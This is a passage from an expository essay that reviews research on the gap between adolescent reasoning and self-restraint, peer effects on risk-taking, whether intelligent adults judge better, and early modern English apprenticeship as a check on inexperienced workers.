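| Psychosocial maturity | Tower of London | Time spent thinking about a puzzle before the first move |

Icenogle and colleagues fitted curves to the scores by age and looked at where they levelled off, rather than choosing a score that counted as adult. Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. Psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range, without levelling off. The finding that restraint reaches adult levels after 18 therefore means only that older people still scored higher than 18-year-olds, and does not give an age at which development ends.

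Age also predicted an individual's restraint only weakly, since a straight-line fit to age explained just 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen 25-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen 17-year-old only about 62% of the time. Some of that overlap probably arises because the tasks measure individuals imprecisely.

Cognitive capacity followed much the same course in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity varied more:

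| Psychosocial maturity between 10 and 30 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Rose steadily | China, Cyprus, India, Italy, Philippines, Sweden, Thailand |
| Rose through the teens, then levelled off in the twenties | United States |
| Rose until the mid-twenties, then fell | Colombia |
| Showed no significant change with age | Jordan, Kenya |

In *Coming of Age* (2018), a doctoral dissertation on the same data, Icenogle gave these exceptions more weight than the article's abstract did. In some countries, self-restraint reached adult levels at the same age as reasoning, or earlier. Icenogle concluded that separate legal ages for different purposes were reasonable "at least in the U.S." and that the implications for other countries were unclear.

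The study was cross-sectional, so it compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up. It therefore cannot show that any individual's reasoning matured before their self-restraint. A 12-year-old and a 28-year-old from the same city have also had different schooling and upbringing, and the study cannot separate the effects of those generational differences from the effects of age. All the participants came from cities, so the results may not hold in the countryside.

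The calm sessions also limit what the study can show. Someone who solves a puzzle alone at home is under little pressure, so the study could only suggest how that person would behave in an exciting or frightening situation. Experiments that change the situation provide more direct evidence.

### The dual-systems model

Researchers first tried to explain teenage risk-taking as poor reasoning about risk. Albert, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making*, report that this approach achieved little, because adolescents in laboratories weighed risks as competently as adults. They suggest that the problem was the laboratory setting, where teenagers are alone in a quiet room, while much real risk-taking happens among friends. They quote a teenager who would overtake a line of eight cars with friends in the car, but not alone, because "that's no fun."

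Psychologists distinguish cold decisions, which people make calmly and with time to think, from hot ones, which they make when excited, upset or under pressure. A 16-year-old who discusses a treatment with a doctor and decides a week later is making a cold decision. The same person makes a hot one when friends in the back seat urge them to run a red light.

The dual-systems model explains why the two kinds of decision might mature at different ages. *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking* (Steinberg, 2008) argues that changes in the brain's dopamine system at puberty make rewards more attractive, especially in the company of peers, while the capacity for self-control develops more slowly. On this account, risk-taking rises at puberty and falls as self-control matures. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013)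 places the reward system mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. It places the control system mainly in the lateral prefrontal, parietal and anterior cingulate cortices.

The model therefore involves more than the maturity gap. If slow growth in self-control were the only cause, children would take the most risks, and risk-taking would fall steadily with age. To explain a peak in adolescence, the model also has to include a rise in the pull of rewards at puberty.

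Albert and colleagues propose that teenagers' feelings about being with friends spill over and make any immediate reward look better. A similar effect appeared in an experiment with adults. People shown happy faces that they did not consciously notice poured and drank more of an unfamiliar drink than people shown angry faces, though both groups reported the same mood. Albert and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger in teenagers because they respond more to social signals and have less control over impulses.

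### Friends watching a driving game

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, tested 306 people in three age groups. One task was a computer game called Chicken, in which players drive a car as far as they can but risk crashing into a wall that appears without warning. Gardner and Steinberg randomly assigned people to play alone or with two others of the same age in the room.

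Players of all ages took about the same amount of risk when alone. With company, the youngest group (average age 14) scored twice as high on an index of risky driving as it did alone, and the middle group (average age 19) scored about 50% higher. Company made no difference to the adults (average age 37). This design avoids one weakness of the eleven-country study because it compares people of the same age on the same task and changes only whether they have company.

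Chein, Albert and colleagues (2011), in *Peers increase adolescent risk taking*, scanned people's brains during another driving game, Stoplight. Players drive through 20 junctions as fast as they can and decide at each yellow light whether to stop, which causes a short delay, or drive on, which may cause a crash and a longer delay. Each person played once alone and once while two friends watched on a monitor in another room. Adolescents took more risks when their friends were watching, and the reward regions of their brains were more active. Adults did not take more risks when watched.

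Other results suggest that friends increase the appeal of a reward without weakening self-control directly. Albert and colleagues had 18- and 19-year-olds do several tasks alone or with two peers. Those with peers took more risks on the Stoplight task and were keener on immediate rewards, but they did no worse on a test of holding back a response. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (Mercurio, García-López and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate scanning study of 28 adolescents, in which the presence of peers hardly affected the brain's usual control regions.

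Later experiments have often found smaller effects or none. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making...*, gave Stoplight to 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 and found no overall effect of peers. Boys and girls took equal risks alone, but boys took more risks than girls in groups of three. The comparison was imperfect because the pupils who played "alone" sat in one classroom with headphones on, and only 79 of the 120 pupils in the group condition finished the game. Scores did predict how much drinking, delinquency and dangerous behaviour in traffic the pupils reported, so the game probably measures a real tendency to take risks.

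*Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined 186 results from 53 reports on more than 5,000 people. Being watched by peers raised adolescents' risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen adolescent with an audience would take more risk than one without about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Results differed widely between studies, and the effect was significant only when the peers also expressed a liking for risk.

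The doubling in the Chicken game therefore doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Friends who urge a teenager on are more likely to be a danger than friends who only watch. This makes the finding more useful to anyone who supervises young people, because it is easier to change what a group encourages than the age of its members.

### Whether the gap depends on the tests

Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, argued that the gap results from the choice of measures. They were criticising an American study of more than 900 people that Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues had published in the same issue of *American Psychologist*, and that Icenogle and colleagues later extended to other countries. Fischer and colleagues argued that reasoning and psychosocial functioning both develop along complex paths, and that narrow,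 biased tests had measured only part of each, so comparing the results produced a misleading difference in age.

The tests give some grounds for this charge. A memory score that can't exceed eight may stop rising while the ability behind it is still improving. None of the three cognitive tasks in the eleven-country study required people to weigh evidence or foresee the consequences of a decision, so an adult score at 16 does not show that a 16-year-old can judge a contract as well as an adult. The choice of measures may also affect the age at which restraint appears to mature. According to UCI News, the American study measured impulse control, sensation-seeking, risk perception and awareness of long-term consequences, among other things, and put emotional maturity after 22.

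Steinberg and colleagues replied that the law needs clear age limits. They argued that if development is too varied and too dependent on circumstances to set any general age, the only logical alternative is impractical and unhelpful in a legal setting. This is a good defence of having age limits, but it does not show that the tests identify the right ages. The peer experiments better answer the objection that the gap is an artefact, because they do not compare one kind of test with another. But their average effect is small, so they cannot support a large gap on their own.

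Later research has revised the estimated age at which cognitive control matures. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Two of the datasets followed the same people over time. The 23 measures covered executive function, the skills people use to pursue a goal, such as holding information in mind, planning and suppressing a response. Performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15 and more slowly between 15 and 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

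Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also criticised how earlier studies had dated maturity. Many fitted a curve whose shape the researchers had chosen in advance, such as a straight line or a parabola, which can miss the age at which development stops. Their own method took the curve's shape from the data and then tested, for every tenth of a year of age, whether performance was still changing.

These results suggest that some of the skills behind good reasoning are still improving after 16, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of maturity. They also make the boundary between the two less clear, because Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues counted tower puzzles as tests of executive function, while Icenogle and colleagues used the time before the first move in such a puzzle as a sign of psychosocial maturity. However, the newer study did not measure reward-seeking or the influence of friends, so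 it did not test the other half of the dual-systems model.

Control skills also seem to be organised differently as adolescents get older. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* (2025) followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18. From 11 to about 15, suppressing responses, switching between tasks and updating memory behaved as three separate skills. After that, the first two merged into one. A single score for "control" may therefore measure somewhat different things at 13 and at 17.

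### Exploration by people who lack experience

Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) make a more basic objection in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*. They accept that adolescence brings risk but deny that most of it comes from weak control. They distinguish three kinds of risk-taking, which develop differently.

Acting without thinking peaks in adolescence, but mainly in a minority whose self-control was already poor in childhood and often stays poor. From childhood onwards, people become less likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, or to gamble at known odds. Taking a chance when the odds are unknown may peak in adolescence, and Romer and colleagues regard this as exploration. Adolescents who seek excitement tend to have better working memory than others, which is evidence against a lack of control. In one experiment, adults disliked unknown odds so much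 that they accepted a much lower average payoff to avoid them, while adolescents came closer to the choice an economist would call rational.

Drug use illustrates the difference between being impulsive and seeking excitement. In a group of young people in Philadelphia, those who used drugs increasingly often between 13 and 15 were much more likely to be impulsive than to seek excitement. The excitement-seekers tried drugs but did not usually become regular users. American surveys since 1975 also show that teenagers use less alcohol, tobacco and marijuana in years when they think these are more harmful, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.83. Teenagers who could not control themselves would presumably respond less to information about danger.

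Romer and colleagues add that the harm peaks later than the dual-systems model predicts. If an imbalance between reward-seeking and self-control caused it, it should peak in the middle of adolescence. But gonorrhoea and chlamydia are most common between 20 and 24, and heavy drinking stays common throughout the twenties. By then self-control is nearly mature and the taste for excitement is declining, but people still have little experience.

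Defenders of the model can reply that harm depends on opportunity as well as inclination. Parents watch a 20-year-old less closely than a 14-year-old, and the 20-year-old can buy more, travel further and stay out later. In the formula for expected harm, reach grows while supervision shrinks, so harm could rise even as each decision gets better. Romer and colleagues accept that opportunity matters, but attribute the later harm mostly to people who were impulsive from the start.

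Laboratory tasks should help settle the dispute because they give everyone the same opportunities to take risks. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking*, a review built on a meta-analysis of such tasks, reports that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. When the task let people opt out of a risk, adolescents took fewer risks than children. These findings count against a general peak in risk-taking in adolescence, although most laboratory tasks are calm and the model predicts the peak mainly for emotionally charged decisions.

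Newer work pays more attention to exploration. *The connecting brain in context* (2024) describes adolescents' willingness to act when the odds are unknown as a way of gathering information for later decisions. In *Explore with Me* (2022), Lorenz and Kray had 184 people aged 8 to 18 play a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. When peers were watching, participants took fewer risks and explored more. Researchers still widely use the older dual-systems model. *Shared and Unique Patterns of Dysregulated Dual Systems* (2026), for example, applies it to problem gaming and attention deficit disorder.

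Exploration helps an inexperienced person only if they learn from the results. In an experiment that Mercurio and colleagues describe, volunteers chose between symbols that brought a reward, a punishment or nothing. Adults learned from feedback to avoid the punishing symbols, but teenagers had more trouble doing so.

Both accounts are probably right about some young people. The minority who act without thinking fit the dual-systems model well, but Romer and colleagues better explain why so many sensible teenagers take chances. The two accounts imply different precautions. A young person who cannot yet resist an impulse needs somebody to control the situation until they can. One who is exploring and lacks experience needs chances to make mistakes where mistakes do little harm, because keeping them away from every risk would delay the learning that makes them safer.

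### Different ages for different decisions

American courts used research on adolescents before most of these disputes developed. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, partly because young people are less mature and more open to pressure from their peers. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) ended life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) ended mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles convicted of homicide.

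Supporters of the young defendants in *Graham* and its companion case, *Sullivan v. Florida*, cited psychological research to the Court. Equal Justice Initiative's *Science on Adolescent Development* collects research they cited, including Steinberg's paper on the dual-systems model and a review in which he describes adolescents as more impulsive than adults and "more sensitive to short-term rewards." The eleven-country study appeared in 2019, so it could not have influenced any of these decisions.

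The maturity gap also helped explain an apparent contradiction in the positions of the American Psychological Association (APA). In *Hodgson v. Minnesota*, a 1990 abortion case, the APA had argued that adolescents could make sound decisions about their own medical care. In *Roper* it argued that they were too immature to face execution, and Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out the inconsistency in his dissent. Steinberg and colleagues defended both positions, arguing that a patient can usually take time and get advice, while a teenager who commits a crime is often acting on impulse and in a group.

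That argument fits many juvenile crimes, but it fits *Roper* badly. Christopher Simmons planned the murder in advance, at 17, and told his friends they could get away with it because they were minors. A rule that covers everyone under 18 protects some people whose crimes were deliberate and unemotional. The Court preferred that to asking juries to distinguish lasting depravity from immaturity, which it thought was difficult even for experts.

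Icenogle and colleagues propose one legal age, perhaps 16, for decisions that time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to affect, and another, 18 or older, for decisions they could affect. Voting and consent to medical treatment seem to belong under the lower age, and criminal punishment under the higher. The later finding that executive function settles between 18 and 20 weakens the case for 16 as a sharp boundary, although a person may be competent to vote well before reaching their best score on a memory test.

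Laws vary between countries much more than adolescent psychology does. Mercurio and colleagues found in 2020 that the minimum age of criminal responsibility was 12 in Brazil, Costa Rica and Ecuador and 16 in Argentina. They concluded that brain research cannot set an exact age for any legal purpose, though they thought it supported raising the minimum age rather than lowering it.

In *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, El Damaty, Darcey and colleagues (2022) followed 141 children through three rounds of tests between the ages of 11 and 18. They estimated the children's ages from their performance at control, risk-taking and recognising emotions, typically to within ten months. Boys in advanced puberty seemed less mature than others of the same age, so a boy who looks grown up may need the most supervision. Testing each young person might seem fairer than relying on age,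 but the index shows only whether a child performs like an older or younger one in a laboratory. A court or an employer would need to know how that child behaves under pressure.

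## Whether intelligent adults judge better

The maturity gap closes with age, but adults still differ in ability. If the simplest form of the saying were true of adults, those with the highest intelligence scores would do the most harm. Intelligence tests measure a good part of cleverness because they mostly use unfamiliar problems. No test measures judgement as a whole, so researchers have often studied its failures instead, such as crimes, accidents and biased reasoning.

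### Crime and accidents

The largest study of violent crime comes from Sweden, where until 2007 nearly every man had to take an intelligence test at conscription, at about 18. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström linked the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to their criminal records up to 2009 (*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime...*, 2012). The scores fall into nine bands, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

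The share of men with a violent conviction fell as the band rose, and did not rise again at the top. Frisell and colleagues fitted a probit model, which converts a position on a bell curve into a probability, and found a coefficient of −0.19 per band. Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6% had a violent conviction. For them, the coefficient implies a rate of roughly 11% at a score of 3, 6% at 5 and 2.5% at 7.

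Family background explains part of the difference. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers with each other, the coefficient shrank to −0.10. At that slope, two extra bands would lower a 6% risk only to about 4%. Errors in the test weaken any comparison between brothers, but Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors alone would have left the coefficient between −0.14 and −0.17. Something brothers share at home probably accounts for the rest of the drop.

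Comparing brothers cannot rule out the effects of traits on which they differ about as much as they do in intelligence, such as impulsiveness. If impulsive men tend to have lower intelligence scores, some of the apparent benefit of intelligence may come from restraint. This matters for the saying because self-restraint is part of judgement.

Convictions also undercount crimes. Frisell and colleagues thought that less able offenders are probably easier for the police to identify and probably do worse under interrogation and in court. But this could explain the whole difference between scores of 3 and 7 only if courts convicted abler offenders less than a quarter as often as less able ones.

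Accidents are harder to explain in this way, since nobody has to be caught for an injury to be recorded. In a cohort of 1.1 million Swedish men, 17.9% entered hospital with an unintentional injury during an average of 24 years. Men with lower intelligence scores had a higher risk, even after researchers adjusted for other differences. Most of the injuries came from mishaps such as falls and road accidents, which have little to do with bad aims.

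### Very high scorers

Other studies leave more doubt about the highest scorers. Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, found that crime among Finnish men born in 1987 mostly fell in a straight line as intelligence scores rose, with some sign of a curve at the very lowest and highest scores. Thompson's blog post about the study, *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015), describes the rise in crime at the top as slight. It quotes the estimate that men in the three lowest score bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the three highest. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, also found a curved relation between IQ and offending in American data.

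The Swedish bands are too wide to show whether men with very high IQs offend more. The top band contains about 4% of men, roughly everyone with an IQ above 126. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 300 of the 700,514 men had an IQ above 150, and they made up about 1% of that band. Even if they had offended at five times the band's usual rate, they would have raised its average by only 4%.

In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson (2016) describes a survey of 465 people with IQs of at least 130 and an average of 148.7. They answered questions about 72 offences, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide, and admitted to more offences than a control group of 756 people with an average IQ of 115.4. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) found the same for eight offences that they classed as violent.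 For these, the high scorers reported more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions.

The way Oleson recruited people makes the comparison unreliable. The high scorers were members of a society for the top 0.1%, students at elite universities, and prisoners in the United States and Britain. The controls were students on a distance-learning course and included no group of prisoners, so the high-scoring group was bound to include more serious offenders. The high scorers completed the survey in 1997 and the controls in 2004. Oleson also had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation, and counted carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide as violent offences.

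Marvelli (2017), in a review of Oleson's book, adds that the controls also scored well above average, which makes it hard to compare the results with earlier research on offenders with low scores. Marvelli still sees some evidence that clever offenders escape detection. The survey shows that some very intelligent people commit serious crimes, but it cannot show how common such people are.

### Reasoning in favour of one's own side

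Honest people can also judge badly. Much of the research on how they do so concerns myside bias, the tendency to produce and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed experiments on this bias and concluded that its size has very little relation to intelligence.

In one task, American students read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The difference was as large among students above the median in ability as among those below it.

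Part of that difference may arise because some people are reluctant to tell a foreign country what to do. But the same pattern appeared in tasks where this reluctance was not a factor. Smokers were less willing than others to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers played down the risks of alcohol. The researchers found such a bias on 15 topics, and it was not smaller in the more able group on any of them.

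Intelligence does help when someone tells people what to guard against. In some tasks, people must judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, one of which may be absurd, such as that everything people smoke is good for their health. The instructions tell them to treat the premises as true whatever they believe. More intelligent people do better on these tasks because they are better at setting a belief aside once they know they must. Stanovich, West and Toplak argue that more intelligent people are no better at noticing that they need to set a belief aside when nobody tells them.

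The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists several similar biases, including anchoring (being drawn towards an irrelevant number) and framing (answering differently when the wording of a choice changes). Both are largely independent of intelligence in experiments where each person sees only one version of a question. Someone who sees both versions can notice the inconsistency, but people rarely see both outside the laboratory.

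These results do not show that good thinking is unrelated to intelligence. Burgoyne et al. (2021) point out in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that scores on tests of rationality correlate positively with the ability to solve new problems. Most of the myside experiments also used university students, whose scores vary less than those of the general population, and a narrow range can hide a correlation. Still, some of the correlations were almost exactly zero, which is surprising even among students.

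### Numeracy and political bias

A bias that stays the same at every level of ability would already limit what cleverness can do for judgement. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues proposed something worse, that skill with numbers makes political bias larger. In 2013 Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains the problem with these figures:

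| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Most people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the ban increased crime. Comparing proportions, which is the correct method, shows that crime rose less often in cities with a ban. In another version, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Each participant saw only one version, and 59% answered incorrectly.

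When the table was about skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth found the right answer. When it was about guns, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the reader's party.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three questions correctly on a nine-question numeracy test with people who had answered seven correctly. People whose politics fitted the right answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate.

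Their explanation is that people stop thinking when a quick answer pleases them. At a glance, the table above seems to show that gun control has failed. A liberal Democrat therefore has a motive to look again and, if numerate, works out the proportions and finds the right answer. A conservative Republican sees the result they expected and looks no further, however good they are with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues think this is sensible for the individual. One voter's mistake about gun control changes no law, but a voter who disagrees with friends about it may lose their trust. On this account, the numerate partisan has the kind of cleverness Aristotle described, the ability to achieve a given goal, and uses it to stay in good standing with a group. Teaching statistics would not help, because the person already has the skill and is choosing when to use it.

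The evidence was weaker than the story suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true increase could have been very small. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted ten later attempts by other teams to find the effect. By their count, one succeeded, in Australia, six failed and three had mixed results.

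Researchers define a successful replication in different ways. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), a study of 746 Western Europeans and their views on immigration, is one of the six failures, although it reported reproducing the effect. It did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised, which was the most striking part of the original claim.

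Kahan objected to some of the reported failures to replicate his study. In an email published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman, 2018), he told two researchers that their sample differed from his in size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and politics. He thought it misleading to call such a result a failed replication. The objection is reasonable because a small or uniform sample can easily miss a difference between two gaps.

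Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to address it. They tested 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. Each person read a table with Kahan's numbers about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped just as much when the right answer went against their politics.

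For gun control, politics even appeared to affect the less numerate half more. It changed their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 2 points for the more numerate half, although this difference was not statistically significant. Only about 470 people saw the gun table, somewhat fewer than in the original experiment, so this result alone is uncertain. The five topics together are much stronger evidence against Kahan's claim.

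*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports three studies in which 2,799 people interpreted data on gun control. The studies again found a political bias unrelated to numeracy. People reached the right conclusion more often when they liked it, but often for invalid reasons, which undermines the idea that they had looked harder at the figures and found the correct method. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

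*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but their attitudes biased their answers just as much as other people's. In a study published in 2025, 504 people in Britain rated news messages, and those who were better at questioning their first intuition were, if anything, slightly less partisan about politics.

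Kahan's stronger claim, that skill deepens political bias, therefore looks doubtful as a general rule. The later results, which come from a much broader range of people than university students, fit the view of Stanovich, West and Toplak better. Able people make fewer mistakes with evidence, but they favour their own side about as much as everyone else does.

### Measures of wise reasoning

Some psychologists try to measure good judgement itself. Igor Grossmann and colleagues have asked people to read about conflicts between individuals or between social groups and talk about how each might develop. Raters give higher scores to people who admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other points of view, recognise that circumstances may change and look for a compromise. In other tests, people recall a difficult situation of their own and report how they thought about it.

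These criteria cover several parts of judgement, but not whether a person's aims are good. Scores on them tend to rise with intelligence scores, but only weakly. For example, with a correlation of 0.2, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random would also reason more wisely about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

The correlation between intelligence and wisdom looks weak partly because the tests are imprecise. If two abilities had a true correlation of 0.3, tests with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 would show a correlation of only about 0.24. The wisdom tests also depend heavily on what people say, and a fluent adult can mention the other side's view without letting it affect a decision. Even a weak positive correlation is evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people less wise, but it also means that an employer who selects for intelligence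 will get only a little more wisdom.

### Average harm and worst harm

Most of these studies measure how often people go wrong. In the harm formula, they show that ability tends to lower the chance of an error per action, but they show much less about the loss from each error. The Swedish study recorded whether a man had any violent conviction, so it treated one assault the same as ten and left out fraud and computer crime. Robert Morris's worm disrupted thousands of computers, but a criminal register would list it as a single non-violent offence.

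The average harm per person and the worst harm any one person can do can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 each cause a loss of 1. In an abler group of the same size, 20 people each cause a loss of 1, but one other member has the skill to cause a loss of 50, and does. The abler group causes a total loss of 70 instead of 100, so its average is lower, but its most harmful member does fifty times as much damage as anyone in the other group.

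Surveys and registers are poorly suited to finding that person. If one adult in 100,000 had both the ability and the wish to do enormous damage, a survey of 465 people would have a less than 1% chance of including one. A register of 700,000 would contain about seven, far too few to change the average. So Sima Guang's tiger with wings could exist even though intelligent people commit fewer crimes on average.

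Whether average or worst-case behaviour matters depends on the decision. An insurer that covers a million drivers can work with averages, because no single driver can ruin it. A bank that gives one trader control of its reserves has to consider the worst the trader could do. A trader with a high intelligence score is less likely to make careless mistakes, but the score does not show what the trader wants, or whether the trader will notice when a favourite theory stops working.

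## Apprenticeship as a limit on harm

A seventeenth-century London merchant who took on an apprentice could not know what the youth wanted or how well he would resist temptation. The apprentice was usually about 17 and often a stranger from another county. He lived in the merchant's house, handled the goods and after some years might trade abroad with the merchant's money. Apprenticeship gave both sides some protection. It was a fixed term of work and training under a master, who answered for the learner and limited what he was allowed to do.

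Apprenticeship was also very common. *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (Wallis, 2007) cites estimates that apprentices made up about a tenth of London's population in both 1550 and 1700, and that two-thirds of the men living there in 1550 had served an apprenticeship. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 extended London's customs to other English towns. Apprentices had to serve at least seven years and be at least 24 when they finished, and nobody could enter most trades outside farming without serving an apprenticeship. A youth who began at 17 therefore stayed under a master through much of the maturity gap.

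### From indenture to release

An apprenticeship began with an indenture, a written contract. In London, the clerks of the guilds, the associations of masters in each trade, drew it up on a standard form, usually for 12 pence (Kissane, Minns and colleagues, 2016, *Contracting for Apprenticeship in Early Modern Europe*). Before signing, the master could take the youth on trial. *Rules and Reality* (Minns and Wallis, 2009) identified 33 London youths who were within six months of signing when tax assessors called in 1695, and 42% of them already lived with their future masters. Families often paid the master a fee, called a premium, and gave bonds for the youth's honesty. The trial let the master send a thief home before signing the indenture. If the youth stole later, the bond made the family bear part of the loss.

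Written contracts seem to have mattered most where an apprentice could do expensive damage. In the Southern Netherlands, where many masters did without them, they appear mainly among goldsmiths, silversmiths and diamond workers. Kissane and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the materials these apprentices handled were valuable.

The apprentice then moved into the master's house. Wallis found evidence in London Mayor's Court records of where 58 apprentices lived in the 1690s, and all of them lived with their masters. A master living with his apprentice could notice drunkenness or missing stock within a day. The arrangement also obliged him to provide food and lodging even when trade was slack or the apprentice fell ill. It put the apprentice at risk, since a violent master was hard to escape in his own house.

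A merchant's apprentice also promised to avoid many temptations. The version in The Bluecoat's *Rules for an Apprenticeship* barred him from wasting or lending his master's goods, marrying, frequenting taverns and playhouses, or staying away without leave. He could buy and sell for himself only with his master's permission, and he could not play cards, dice or other unlawful games "whereby his Said Master may have any Loss."

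As that wording suggests, the promises mainly protected the master. An apprentice with gambling debts could steal goods from the shop, and one who traded on his own account might keep the best bargains for himself. A married apprentice would have needed money for his own household. If an apprentice broke a promise, the master bore the loss first, though he might recover some of it from the family's bond. The rules also kept young men away from places where friends might urge them to take risks.

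In return the master promised to teach his trade as well as he could. Wallis (2018), in *Between apprenticeship and skill*, studied disputes in the Mayor's Court and found that keeping this promise did not require many lessons. Witnesses defended masters by saying they had given apprentices access to real work and spared them household chores. A druggist had let his apprentice read the firm's account books, and a merchant had sent his to country fairs. Supervision also did not depend on the master alone. A wine cooper's witness said that if the apprentice lacked instruction, it was his own fault, because there was always a journeyman (a trained worker on wages) or a senior apprentice at home.

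The master could also punish his apprentices. Apprentices complained to the courts about excessive beatings, hunger and lack of training, while masters complained about drunkenness, violence and theft. Justices of the peace could settle these disputes and release an apprentice from his contract. When a master abused his power, the apprentice lost out, as did the family if it had paid a large premium. One Bristol master allegedly treated apprentices harshly to drive them away and profit from their premiums.

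Guild officers registered apprentices, heard complaints and limited how many each master could take. The section headings in the *Elizabethan Statute of Artificers* show that the 1563 law also required masters in certain trades to keep one journeyman for every three apprentices. Such a ratio keeps enough trained people in the workshop to notice a beginner's mistakes, although it also guarantees work for journeymen. If inspection failed, customers got poor goods and the apprentice lost his main protection against a bad master.

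The seven-year term delayed the time when nobody would check the young man's work. To trade independently in London or Bristol, he normally had to become a freeman, or citizen, of the city. His master first had to swear that the apprentice had served his full time "after the manner of an Apprentice," and according to Minns and Wallis, both could lose their citizenship if the oath was false. From then on he bore his own business losses, but any faults his customers could not detect were at their expense.

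The oath was about time served, so it gave little evidence of skill and no direct evidence of judgement. European guilds often also asked for a masterpiece, a piece of work that demonstrated the range of skills in the trade. But the master who swore the oath had, at least in theory, watched the apprentice for seven years, and he risked his livelihood by lying.

### Reasons that lawmakers gave

The headings of the statute of 1563 give little support for reading it as a safety measure. Most of its forty sections deal with hiring, wages, hours and the duty to work. Unmarried people without property had to enter service, craftsmen had to help with the harvest, and anyone who refused to become an apprentice could go to prison until he agreed. Merchants in market towns could take only apprentices whose parents owned land worth £3 a year, unless the apprentice was their own child. No heading concerns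 faulty work or the judgement of the young. Wallis does think, however, that a wish to control disorderly youths encouraged the state to support long apprenticeships.

Parliament addressed danger much more directly in the *Thames Watermen Act 1728*. Watermen carried passengers and goods along the river for hire, and their apprentices often did the rowing. In the preamble, Parliament complained of the mischief caused by entrusting goods and passengers' lives to apprentices "too weak, unable, and unskilful in the Work," and admitted that earlier laws had not stopped it. Under the new law, an apprentice on the Thames between Gravesend and Windsor could not have sole care of a boat until he was 16 if his father was a waterman, or 17 if his father worked on land.

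Passengers needed this protection because they could not test a rower before boarding. A master who sent a boy out alone saved the cost of hiring a grown man and was in no danger himself if the boat overturned. In most workshops, by contrast, the master owned the materials a beginner spoiled, so he already had a good reason to be careful.

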